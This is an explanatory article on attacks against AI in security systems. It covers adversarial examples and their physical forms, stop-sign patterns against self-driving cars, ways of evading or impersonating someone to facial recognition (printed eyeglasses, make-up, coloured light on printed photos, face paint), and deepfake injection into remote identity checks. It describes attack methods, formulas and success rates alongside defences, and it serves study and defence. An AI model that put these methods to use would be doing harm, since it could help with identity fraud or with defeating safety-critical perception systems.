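# Attacks on AI in security systems: facial recognition, biometrics, drones and autonomous vehicles

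## What these systems do and where they can be attacked

Many security systems and self-driving machines rely on AI models that turn sensor data into decisions. A phone unlocks when its camera image matches the owner's enrolled face. An automated border gate compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph, and a bank's sign-up app compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity card. Police forces search camera footage for people on a watchlist. Some drones use a camera to follow a person, and drone detectors use radar, radio, video or sound to find drones. Security robots patrol warehouses and car parks and raise an alarm when they detect an intruder. Robotaxis carry passengers through traffic without a driver.

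All of these systems take in information from places their operators do not control. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can influence it. An office computer's attack surface is mostly its network connections, files and passwords. A camera adds anything that can appear in its view, such as faces, clothes, road signs or a patch of light on a wall.

Attempts to exploit this are older than modern AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces the research to the 2000s, when experimenters fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints and got spam past filters by slightly changing its wording. In 2013, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such deceptions for neural networks, which now do most image recognition.

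### From sensor to action

A border gate and a robotaxi work in the same basic steps. A sensor records the world as numbers. A model interprets the numbers, for example as the position and type of an object or as a score for how alike two faces are. A decision rule uses the interpretation to choose an action, such as opening the gate if the score passes a threshold, and a lock, a brake or a police officer carries it out.

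Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, divide a vehicle's decision link into planning, which sets the path, and control, which works the steering and brakes. They point out that the output of the perception models goes straight into these stages with minimal human oversight. Some newer designs use one model for everything between camera and steering, which leaves engineers fewer places to add a check.

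In this example, a car is approaching a stop sign. In each video frame, a detector draws a box around the sign and labels it. A tracker links the boxes over time. It opens a record once the detector has found the sign in a few consecutive frames, and deletes the record after a set number of consecutive misses. The planner stops the car for any sign on record. If someone has stuck a pattern on the sign that makes the detector miss it for long enough, the tracker deletes the record. The planner then plots a path through the junction, the controller holds the speed, and the car crosses the stop line, even though every component after the detector has worked as designed. The system can still recover if the detector finds the sign again in a few frames while the car has room to brake, because the tracker then restores the record and the planner stops the car.

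### How an adversarial example works

The altered stop sign is an adversarial example: an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would usually read it correctly. To a model, an image is a long list of numbers $x$, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The attacker looks for a change $d$ that solves

$$\max_{d}\; L\big(f(x+d),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert d\rVert\le\varepsilon .$$

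Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct answer, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this formula in which the limit can apply to single pixels, to the visible difference or to the meaning of the picture. An attacker can also confine the change to one area, such as a printed patch. The patch can then be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, while $d$ is zero everywhere else.

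The search for $d$ borrows the main tool of training. A developer trains a model by calculating how the loss responds to each of the model's internal weights, and then adjusting the weights to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to push the loss up:

1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss for the correct answer.
2. Work backwards through the model to get the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter.
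3. Slightly brighten the pixels where brightening raises the loss, and darken the pixels where darkening does.
4. Repeat from the new image, trimming the total change whenever it exceeds $\varepsilon$.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a single step is often enough to fool a model. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full allowance: $d=\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. It is fast but less precise, and several smaller steps give better results, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer computes the loss for that answer and moves the pixels to lower it.

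Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation for why such small changes to each pixel work. It starts with the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight, and the weights have average size $m$, the total changes by $\varepsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.005 per input, the total changes by 5, which can easily decide between two labels. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the increases and decreases it causes cancel out. Neural networks are more complicated, but their designers make them behave in fairly linear ways so that they are easier to train.

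In the 2014 experiments, changing each pixel by 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 caused a simple classifier to misread 99.9% of handwritten digits and a stronger network to misread 89.4%. On a photograph, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, changed the label assigned by a leading network of the time. Those networks are long obsolete, but versions of the method remain standard in tests of current models. There are other explanations for why it works besides the linear one. NIST mentions that models may rely on image features that do not match human perception.

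### Making the change survive in the physical world

The recipe above assumes that the attacker can edit the pixels the model receives, which someone standing at a roadside cannot do. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, break a physical attack into four steps: compute the change on a computer, manufacture it, let the sensor capture it, and check whether the model makes a mistake. Manufacture and capture both degrade the pattern. Printing shifts the colours, and the camera adds noise and blur. Distance shrinks the pattern, an oblique angle squashes it, and sunlight washes it out. A change of 0.007 per pixel would vanish. Physical patterns therefore have to be much stronger than digital ones. This also makes them visible, so their makers tend to disguise them as decoration or graffiti.

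Strength alone is not enough, because a pattern computed for one view can fail when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the distortions inside the optimisation. They called the method expectation over transformation. It looks for an altered object $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\mathrm{dist}(t(x'),t(x))\big].$$

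$T$ is a collection of distortions, such as rotations, distances, lighting conditions, camera noise and printing errors, and $t$ is one random draw from it. The first term is the model's average confidence in the attacker's chosen answer $y^{*}$ across these conditions. The second penalises visible difference from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. At each step the program renders the object under a new batch of conditions, computes a gradient for each, and moves in the average direction. The resulting pattern works tolerably well from most views, even if it isn't ideal for any single one.

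The team 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern computed this way and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso, as the team intended, in 59. The team also found that the change has to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions. The experiment showed that physical adversarial examples exist, which some researchers had doubted. However, it used still photographs of small objects, and the team had full access to the classifier, so it did not establish whether such examples would work against a moving machine whose model the attacker has never seen.

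### Where each kind of attack enters the chain

Adversarial examples are one way in among several. The main kinds of attack differ in the link they reach first.

| Kind of attack | Point of entry | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Physical adversarial example | The scene in front of the sensor | Adds a pattern, object or light that leads the model to a wrong output |
| Presentation attack | The scene in front of a biometric sensor | Shows a fake or altered trait, such as a mask, a photograph or a replayed voice |
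| Sensor spoofing | The sensor's own measurement | Sends false signals, for example laser pulses into a LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light |
| Injection attack | Between the sensor and the model | Feeds false images or sound into an identity check behind the camera or microphone |
| Poisoned training data | The model, before it enters service | Adds or alters examples from which the model learns |
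| Software intrusion | Any computer or network in the system | Breaks in and changes data, code or commands |

The rows overlap. Someone who wears specially printed spectacles in front of a face scanner is using an adversarial example to carry out a presentation attack. A good silicone mask is also a presentation attack, but it can be made without computing a gradient and might fool a human guard as well. An attacker who injects a video into a bank's app can also alter the video's pixels first. The tiny digital changes of 2014 then become usable again, because they don't have to survive being printed and captured by a camera.

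Poisoning requires the attacker to have access long before the attack. Its most insidious form is the backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input, so ordinary testing may never reveal it. An adversarial example exploits weaknesses the model already has, without altering it. Software intrusion can bypass the model altogether. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite attacks that insert false messages into a car's internal network, as well as false satellite-navigation signals, and judge the defences against both to be relatively mature. NIST leaves conventional break-ins out of its classification of attacks on machine learning, on the grounds that existing cybersecurity schemes cover them.

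Most recorded real-world attacks are cruder than those in the research. NIST cites the identity-checking company ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, many of them aimed at pandemic unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered footage) or held up pictures of somebody else. NIST also describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation to compute the changes. Defenders who prepare only for computed patterns would therefore overlook the simpler methods used in most recorded attacks.

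### What the attacker knows

The gradient method needs the model's weights. An attack designed with full knowledge of the target model is called a white-box attack, and one designed without it is called a black-box attack. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. White-box tests are useful to defenders as a worst case. They are less useful for judging what an outsider could do to a bank's app whose model runs on a server, because the outsider wouldn't normally have the weights.

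A black-box attacker has two main options. The first is to query the target repeatedly and infer from its answers which changes help. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is feasible against an online service but hard to imagine at a staffed border gate. The second is to obtain or train a stand-in model, usually called a surrogate, and use full access to it to compute an adversarial example. The attacker then hopes that the example transfers, meaning that it causes the same mistake in the real target.

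Images altered to fool one deepfake detector can also fool others, but the measured success rate depends heavily on how one counts. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 models to flag manipulated faces, altered 2,000 fake images to get past each one, and then tried the altered images on all the others. On average, 7.21% of the fakes that a detector had previously caught got through with one attack method, and 19.52% with another. The figure rose to 64.48% when they counted an attack as successful if any permitted surrogate (the model used to craft the altered image), combined with either method, had produced a version that worked. It rose this far even though they had excluded surrogates that shared the target's exact architecture or whose training data contained all of the target's training fakes.

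That last number is an upper limit because it assumes that the attacker picks the right version of every image, which takes luck or many tries. A service that allows endless retries brings the attacker closer to that limit, while one that locks the account after three failures keeps the attacker nearer the average. Attacks also transfer better between similar models. Under the first method, a shared architecture raised success by about 22 percentage points. Under the second, shared pretraining (the general training before a model is trained for its specific task) raised it by 21 points, and shared training data by 19. A company therefore makes transfer easier if it builds its product on a popular public model and discloses which one.

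*Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed, however well they do on average. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) considers it impractical for defenders to map the risk completely, because there are too many possible surrogate models and perturbations. It proposes testing each product against a selection of surrogates, some similar to the product's model and some very different.

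### From a wrong output to a wrong action

An attack succeeds at the model level when the model errs on an input, and at the system level when that error makes the whole product behave wrongly. Most published success rates measure model-level success. Many attacks with impressive model-level results fail at the system level.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether patterns that hide stop signs from detectors also make a car run the signs. They printed full-size signs carrying the strongest published patterns, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres to 4, and recorded how often four detectors missed the sign at each distance. They then fed those miss rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The best pattern made its detector miss the sign in 71.2% of cases. The simulated car never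 ran the sign in ten runs for each combination of pattern, detector and speed (25, 30 and 35 miles per hour).

The patterns worked best at long distances, where the car did not yet need to react. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. With one of the patterns, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. One tracker setting the team tried drops an object after six consecutive misses. If each frame is an independent draw, as in the simulation, the chance of missing the sign in six given consecutive frames is less than one in a million at that detection rate, compared with almost nine in ten at a miss rate of 98%.

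Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to account for the car's approach and braking. Earlier attacks had given every apparent size of the sign equal weight, although an approaching camera records far more frames in which the sign looks small than large. The new patterns were optimised for that distribution and for the distances at which missing the sign affects braking. Violations rose from none to around 70% of runs on average. A low system-level violation rate may therefore reflect an attack optimised for the wrong objective, and is weak evidence that the car would withstand a better-designed one.

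The original result of zero is less reliable than it looks. With other tracker and braking settings, one of the unmodified patterns made the car run the sign in up to half the trials. An existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors led to simulated collisions in about 47% of trials before any redesign. The simulation also treated misses as independent from frame to frame. Real misses probably cluster because consecutive frames look alike, which would make it easier for the car to lose track of the sign.

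Timing matters just as much when the attacker wants the car to react to something that is not there. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested a flower pattern, designed to make detectors see a stop sign, on the shirts of simulated pedestrians. Mounted on a signpost, the pattern stopped the car. On one person's shirt, it biased the detector but was too small to stop the car in any of ten runs. Two people who each wore half the pattern brought the car to a full stop in up to 50% of runs when they walked along with it, but never when they stood still. The false detection had to last long enough for the rest of the driving system to act on it.

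Evidence of this quality is scarce. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found 21 papers that met its criteria among 9,748 search results, 18 on cars and three on drones. Most of the tests ran in simulators, and only four papers assumed an attacker without inside knowledge of the model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for tests on real hardware in which the machine's own movements change what its sensors record next. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends treating simulation, hardware tests and physical trials as separate kinds of evidence, because long physical trials expose delays, worn sensors and human interventions that a short simulation can miss.

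## Eyeglasses, make-up and coloured light against facial recognition

A facial recognition system compares a reference photograph with another picture, usually from a live camera, and decides whether they show the same person. Most systems follow the same steps, which Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, sets out for NIST:

1. Detection: a model finds the face in the image and crops it.
2. Alignment: software turns and scales the crop so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions.
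3. Embedding: a neural network turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, called an embedding or template. Training has taught the network to give similar lists to photographs of one person and dissimilar lists to photographs of different people.
4. Comparison: a formula turns the two lists into a similarity score.
5. Threshold: the system declares a match if the score reaches a value that its operator has chosen.

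A common formula for the score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have nothing in common. Makers also use their own scales. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. One from 2024 scored the pair 6,804 and one from 2025 scored it 0.41, and both scores indicated a strong match. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs. For one of them, a threshold low enough to accept the pair would also have accepted 48% of comparisons between strangers.

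Two error rates describe how well a system does at a given threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so the operator has to decide which error does more harm. Apple gives a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, the face unlock on its phones.

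### One-to-one checks and gallery searches

A border gate or a phone compares a live face with a single reference, which is called a one-to-one check. NIST tests algorithms for this task on large sets of photographs that the developers never see. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, the March 2026 results covered more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs had a false non-match rate of 1.08% at a false match rate of one in a million. A gate using it would turn away about 108 of every 10,000 honest travellers, and a person holding a random stranger's passport would get through about once in a million attempts.

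A gallery search compares one face with every entry in a database, and each entry is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate is $p$ and the gallery holds $N$ independent entries, none of them the person in the photograph, the chance of at least one false match is

$$P=1-(1-p)^N .$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $N$ at one million, $P=1-0.999999^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.63$. The threshold that let almost no strangers through the border gate produces a false match in about 63% of searches. Reducing that to 1% requires a false match rate of about one in 100 million, and the stricter threshold will miss more of the people who are in the gallery. Real galleries also violate the independence assumption because they contain twins, siblings and people enrolled twice under different names.

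Operators can run a facial recognition search in two ways, according to NIST's slides. For aircraft boarding or access control, where nobody reviews the result, the system reports only entries that score above a threshold. Police investigating a past crime can search without a threshold and have an officer review the highest-scoring candidates. This search returns candidates even when the person isn't in the gallery, so the officer has to catch the false matches. Some countries' laws restrict when police may run face searches.

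Facial recognition has become much more accurate. In 2018 NIST reported that 0.2% of searches failed to return the right photograph, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. By March 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, the algorithm in 11th place put the right person first in 99.93% of searches that compared webcam pictures with 1.6 million mugshots, counting only searches for people who were in the gallery. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps between developers had narrowed by August 2026. Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people, and in 2026 leading algorithms could find him from a picture in full profile. Most remaining errors come from very poor images, decades of ageing, children's faces and injuries.

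False match rates differ widely between groups, which the averages don't show. Grother reports rates for one algorithm at a single fixed threshold, for men aged 20 to 35. Two different men born in Poland matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, compared with about once in 1,550 for two men born in Ghana and once in 1,600 for two born in Vietnam. A Polish and a Ghanaian man matched at most about once in a million. A careful impostor borrows the passport of someone of similar age and origin, so the rate within a group is the relevant one.

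The gap becomes more serious in a search. Suppose a system used the same threshold to compare an innocent passer-by with a list of 1,000 men of his age group and birthplace. By the formula above, the chance of a false match would be about 4% for a man from Poland and nearly half for a man from Ghana. Real searches use stricter thresholds, which lower both figures without necessarily closing the gap. NIST warned in 2019 that such errors in searches could lead to false accusations. It also found that the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups ranked among the most accurate, so buyers need not trade accuracy for fairness. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the differences persisted in one-to-one tests in September 2026.

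### The printed eyeglasses

All these figures come from tests in which nobody is trying to deceive the system. The "impostor" in a false match test is a photograph of another person. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested whether someone could deceive facial recognition using only a pair of glasses with a pattern printed on the frames.

They began on the computer. When they could alter every pixel of a face, they fooled the network in every attempt, with an average change of 1.7 units of brightness per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, so they switched to a much stronger pattern confined to the frames, about 6.5% of the image. To impersonate a person $c$, they looked for a pattern $r$ that solves

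$$\min_{r}\;\sum_{x\in X}L\big(f(x+r),c\big)+\kappa_1\,TV(r)+\kappa_2\,NPS(r).$$

$X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, so the pattern has to work across small changes of pose and expression. $L$ is the loss of the network $f$ for the identity $c$. $TV$ grows with abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras blur, and $NPS$ grows with colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set how much $TV$ and $NPS$ count relative to the loss. To avoid recognition, which the team called dodging, they replaced $c$ with the wearer's own identity and increased the loss.

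Three of the researchers wore the glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room without outside windows, and the team took 30 to 50 photographs per session. The targets were two networks that the team had trained itself, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143, with the wearers among them. Without the patterned glasses, both networks identified all three wearers correctly in every photograph. With the glasses, the attacks succeeded in these shares of the photographs:

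| Wearer | Network | Avoided recognition | Passed as the assigned person | Passed, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | 10 people | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C | 10 people | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| A | 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 people | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| C | 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to avoid recognition by the smaller network. In the standard frames, he was recognised in every photograph. He was the only person who wore glasses in that network's training photographs, and the team suspected that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

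The last column is closest to real use. Without a threshold, the network matches every face to someone, so the attack succeeds if the assigned person scores highest, even by a tiny margin. The team then set thresholds at which the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine photographs and almost no accidental impostors. With these thresholds, two of the six impersonations stopped working and two others became less reliable.

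The experiment showed that a wearable object could fool facial recognition, but only for three people in one room, against networks whose weights the attackers knew in full. The team also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service whose internals they could not see. They uploaded photographs of ten people, from which the service built a recogniser, and then searched for effective glasses using only the names and scores it returned. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. However, they added these glasses to the images digitally and did not test physical pairs.

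### Why avoiding a match is easier than matching a chosen person

In a hypothetical system that accepts scores of 0.4 or more, a new photograph of the attacker scores 0.7 against the attacker's own entry and 0.05 against a chosen stranger's. To avoid a match, the glasses have to lower the first score by a little over 0.3, and any change that moves the embedding far enough from the original will do. To impersonate the stranger, they have to raise the second score by 0.35, which requires moving the embedding towards one particular face. Sharif and colleagues saw a slight sign of this difference even in digital tests. Against a network that recognised 2,622 people, their digital glasses always avoided recognition but succeeded in only 91.67% of impersonation attempts. They suspected that other people's faces sometimes lay between the attacker's and the target's.

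Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and evasion easier. If the operator raises it to 0.5, the impersonator has to increase the similarity score by 0.45, while the evader has to reduce it by only about 0.2. A bank or a phone maker can accept this, because a customer whose face fails to match types a passcode, and an attacker gains nothing by not being recognised. Easier evasion is a problem for a police force looking for a wanted person, who benefits from not being recognised.

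Removing the threshold and having an officer review the best candidates makes evasion harder, because the wanted person has to score below enough strangers to fall off the list. That takes a large change in a small gallery, but a smaller one may be enough in a gallery of many millions, where some strangers will score quite high by chance.

### Make-up, stickers, masks and 3D textures

Sharif and colleagues describe work that preceded the eyeglasses, in which the designer Adam Harvey studied how a popular face detector worked and then devised make-up and hairstyles to defeat it. These were so conspicuous that they would draw people's attention in a place like a bank. Much of the research since 2016 has tried to make wearable patterns look more natural, work from more angles, or work on models the attacker has never seen. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues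 used a neural network to generate the eyeglasses.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attacks that followed. Stickers and patches are easy to print, but they are too flat and stiff to follow the shape and movement of a face. A method called ImU computes lipstick and other make-up that makes one person pass for another. The make-up looks more natural, but ImU needs photographs of both people and a new computation for every pair.

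Another method, AT3D, uses a mathematical model that describes any face in three dimensions with a limited set of coefficients, and searches for coefficients that produce the wrong match. Because the search stays within face-like shapes and textures, the result transfers better to unfamiliar recognition models than a flat patch does. It also got past some checks designed to spot fakes. The attacker has to 3D-print the result and fit it closely to the face. ProjAttacker avoids the printing by projecting a computed mask onto the face as light, but it needs a projector and controlled lighting.

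### Coloured light on a printed photograph

Most of this work assumed that an attack should be hard to notice. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) questioned that assumption in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, because many door cameras are unattended. In their attack, AdvColor, the attacker holds up a printed photograph of the person being impersonated and shines coloured light on it.

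A print of somebody's face already matches that person, so the attacker doesn't need to change the embedding at all. The obstacle is an earlier stage. Many systems first run an anti-spoofing model, which decides whether the camera sees a living face or a copy, and then a quality check that rejects blurred or badly lit faces. Only then do they compare identities. AdvColor uses the light to get the print past the anti-spoofing model without spoiling its quality score. The attacker looks for a colour $c$, which is just three numbers for red, green and blue, that solves

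$$\min_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\mathbf{1}(\text{judged fake})+\lambda\,(1-q)\,\mathbf{1}(\text{judged live})\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the quality score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to quality. As with the 3D-printed turtle, the average runs over a set $T$ of random distortions, here including glare, brightness and camera angle. The search needs no gradient. It tries a swarm of colours, checks which ones the model accepts, and moves the rest towards the most successful.

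In ordinary light, the prints fooled the anti-spoofing model 7% of the time. Under coloured light, with the most favourable arrangement of lamp and camera, they fooled it 96% of the time, and the paper reports 88% success on the full pipeline. By the paper's definition, that 88% counts only photographs that had already passed the anti-spoofing and quality checks, so at most about 84% of all photographs got through the full pipeline.

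Finding a colour took an average of 76 queries when the team ignored physical distortions and more than 24,000 when it included them, enough for any service that limits attempts to detect. But many searches ended at similar colours, so an attacker might be able to reuse one. The best reusable colour fooled the anti-spoofing model in 95% of photographs in one arrangement and 60% in another, where the camera viewed the print at an angle.

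Those results come from a published research model. Cao and colleagues also tested two commercial anti-spoofing products with 500 photographs taken under random colours, and fooled them 10.6% and 3.2% of the time. Access limits kept them from searching for the best colours, so a determined attacker might do better. But the products had defences that the research model lacked. They required the area around the face to be in view, which exposes the edges of the paper, and one often refused to take a picture in strange lighting.

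A 3.2% success rate is reassuring only if attackers get few attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 9% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, and nearly a 50% chance in twenty. Against the weaker product, the chance in three tries would be about 29%. These figures are for passing the anti-spoofing model, which is one stage of the product.

### Painted faces in 2026

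Borsukiewicz and colleagues pursued the opposite goal, evasion, for protesters and other people who want privacy in public. They looked for a single pattern of stripes or chevrons that anyone could paint on. Their program varied only the width, angle and colours to lower the cosine similarity between a painted face and the same face without paint.

In a simulation where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 added the best pattern to existing portraits, the average accuracy of ten recognition models fell to 26.2%. The researchers then painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances. Average accuracy was 99.5% on bare faces and 94.9% with a random pattern. The best pattern lowered it to 80.2%, so most of the effect seen in simulation was lost on real faces.

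Accuracy varied widely between models, falling to 48.7% and 55.3% on two versions of FaceNet, an older design, while a small network from a newer family still scored 97.2%. The pattern did not work well even against TransFace, a transformer (a newer type of network) that the team had full access to when computing it. TransFace still scored 90.7% on the painted volunteers. Good lighting and high image quality made the test hard for the attacker, so recognisers could do worse on grainy street footage. The researchers concede that covering the face would hide a person better.

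### How much works on products in use

Few of these attacks have been tested on complete products. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024. It lists 26 in which researchers photographed people or objects in a laboratory and then fed the pictures to public models or commercial online services, and only four in which they tried complete systems such as phones or payment apps. Even when an online service uses a commercial recognition model, the researcher chooses which photograph to upload, whereas a phone takes pictures with its own sensors and locks after repeated failures.

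Several of the painted volunteers reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore an optimised pattern. The researchers think Apple's strict threshold made this easier, which fits the arithmetic above. These few reports do not show whether paint could let a stranger unlock a phone. The researchers also expect the patterns to work better against searches of very large galleries, where different people's embeddings lie closer together, but they did not test this.

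Cao and colleagues surveyed 40 people who said they worked in the industry, and half said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. Anonymous answers from an online survey platform are weak evidence, but they agree with ID.me's finding of masks and held-up pictures among its attempted frauds. Attackers who can bypass the camera and feed in a deepfake don't need make-up or coloured light.

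### Defences and the attacks that adapted

Limiting attempts is easy and helps against almost all of these attacks, although Sharif and colleagues needed so few queries against Face++ that a generous limit would not have stopped them. Thresholds help only against impersonation. Defences built into the model have worked less well. Cao and colleagues tested ten published defences against AdvColor. Eight aimed to make the anti-spoofing model more robust, but it still misclassified between 40% and 58% of the coloured images. The other two tried to detect altered images and scored 0.52 and 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

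The team then built a defence against this attack. At each training step, a program searched for the colour that caused the most errors and trained the model to resist it. The error rate on coloured images fell to 19%. But when the team reran the attack against the retrained model, it found new colours that fooled the model 85% of the time, with 77% success on the full pipeline by the same measure as before. The search now needed more than 33,000 queries. A defence that works against old attack images can therefore fail against an attacker who knows about it.

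Checks on how the picture is taken may hold up better, because they leave the attacker fewer options. The two commercial products resisted AdvColor partly by requiring a wider view and normal lighting. Grother recommends keeping abnormal images away from the recognition network because, when he shrank faces to 32 by 24 pixels, images of different people began to get high similarity scores. He also urges buyers to replace old algorithms regularly. The painted-face results support this advice, since the older FaceNet models did much worse than most of the others. However, newer models have mostly been tested against patterns designed on flat, simulated faces. The stop-sign patterns became far more dangerous once researchers designed them for a moving car, and face patterns could improve similarly if optimised on photographs of real painted skin.

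## Deepfakes, cloned voices and blended photographs in identity checks

Someone who opens a bank account by phone may never meet an employee of the bank. The app has to work out from a few pictures whether the applicant holds a real identity document and is the person shown on it. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, divide such a check into three subsystems, for the document, the face match and the detection of fakes. From the applicant's side, a typical check runs like this:

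1. Document: the applicant photographs an identity card, and software looks for signs of forgery. Some apps also read the chip in the card or passport.
2. Selfie: the applicant takes a picture or a short video of his or her own face.
3. Liveness test: an anti-spoofing (or liveness) model checks the selfie. An active test asks the applicant to blink or turn the head. A passive test only analyses the images.
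4. Match: the system compares the selfie with the portrait on the document, using embeddings and a threshold as described in the previous section.
5. Decision: the system accepts the applicant, refuses, or passes the case to an employee.

The chip makes the first step much stronger. It holds a portrait and personal data that the issuing state has digitally signed, so the app can detect any later change. Without a chip, the app has to check a plastic card from a phone photo.

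Which step matters most depends on the fraud. A thief with a stolen genuine card passes the document step, but then needs a face that matches the victim's portrait and passes the liveness test. His own face won't match, and a printed photograph of the victim should fail the liveness test. Only the document step can stop a forger who puts his own portrait on a fake card, because his face is live and matches the card.

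### Masks in front of the camera, video behind it

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a mask, a printed photograph or a replayed video during the selfie step of an identity check. Each leaves traces that a liveness model can learn to detect, such as the edge of a mask, the texture of paper or the glare of a screen.

An injection attack inserts images or video between the camera and the liveness model. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two versions that use software that imitates a camera. In the simpler one, the impostor feeds in prepared pictures or video of the victim. In the other, a real camera films the impostor, and a deepfake program swaps in the victim's face before the video reaches the identity check. The injected video contains no paper, screen or mask, so a model trained to detect those may miss the attack, even if it scored well against them.

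*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) explains that a live face swap can pass both the face match and the liveness test, even when the applicant is asked to move. The swapped face resembles the document portrait, and it blinks and turns when the impostor does.

*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments showing that an attacker can both fake a live face and feed fake video to an identity app. In one, a single photograph was enough to animate a face that got past representative commercial liveness systems. In another, a modified Android phone sent recorded or synthetic video to an identity app in place of the camera feed. Remote checks are exposed to this kind of substitution because the phone belongs to the applicant.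 At a border gate, the authority owns the camera and its cable, so an attacker would have to break into the equipment first.

Defenders can test whether the video comes from a real camera, or look for evidence outside the video. Rantahalvari and colleagues, some of whom work for the Finnish identity company Candour, took the second approach, using the phone's motion sensors. People's hands move in characteristic ways when they hold a phone for a selfie, and a fake video feed does not by itself reproduce that movement. They recorded 375 selfie attempts by 30 volunteers on one phone model and trained detectors only on genuine recordings. They then tested three kinds of simulated attack: a phone lying on a table or mount, a phone held up to another screen, and genuine recordings with the moment of capture shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds.

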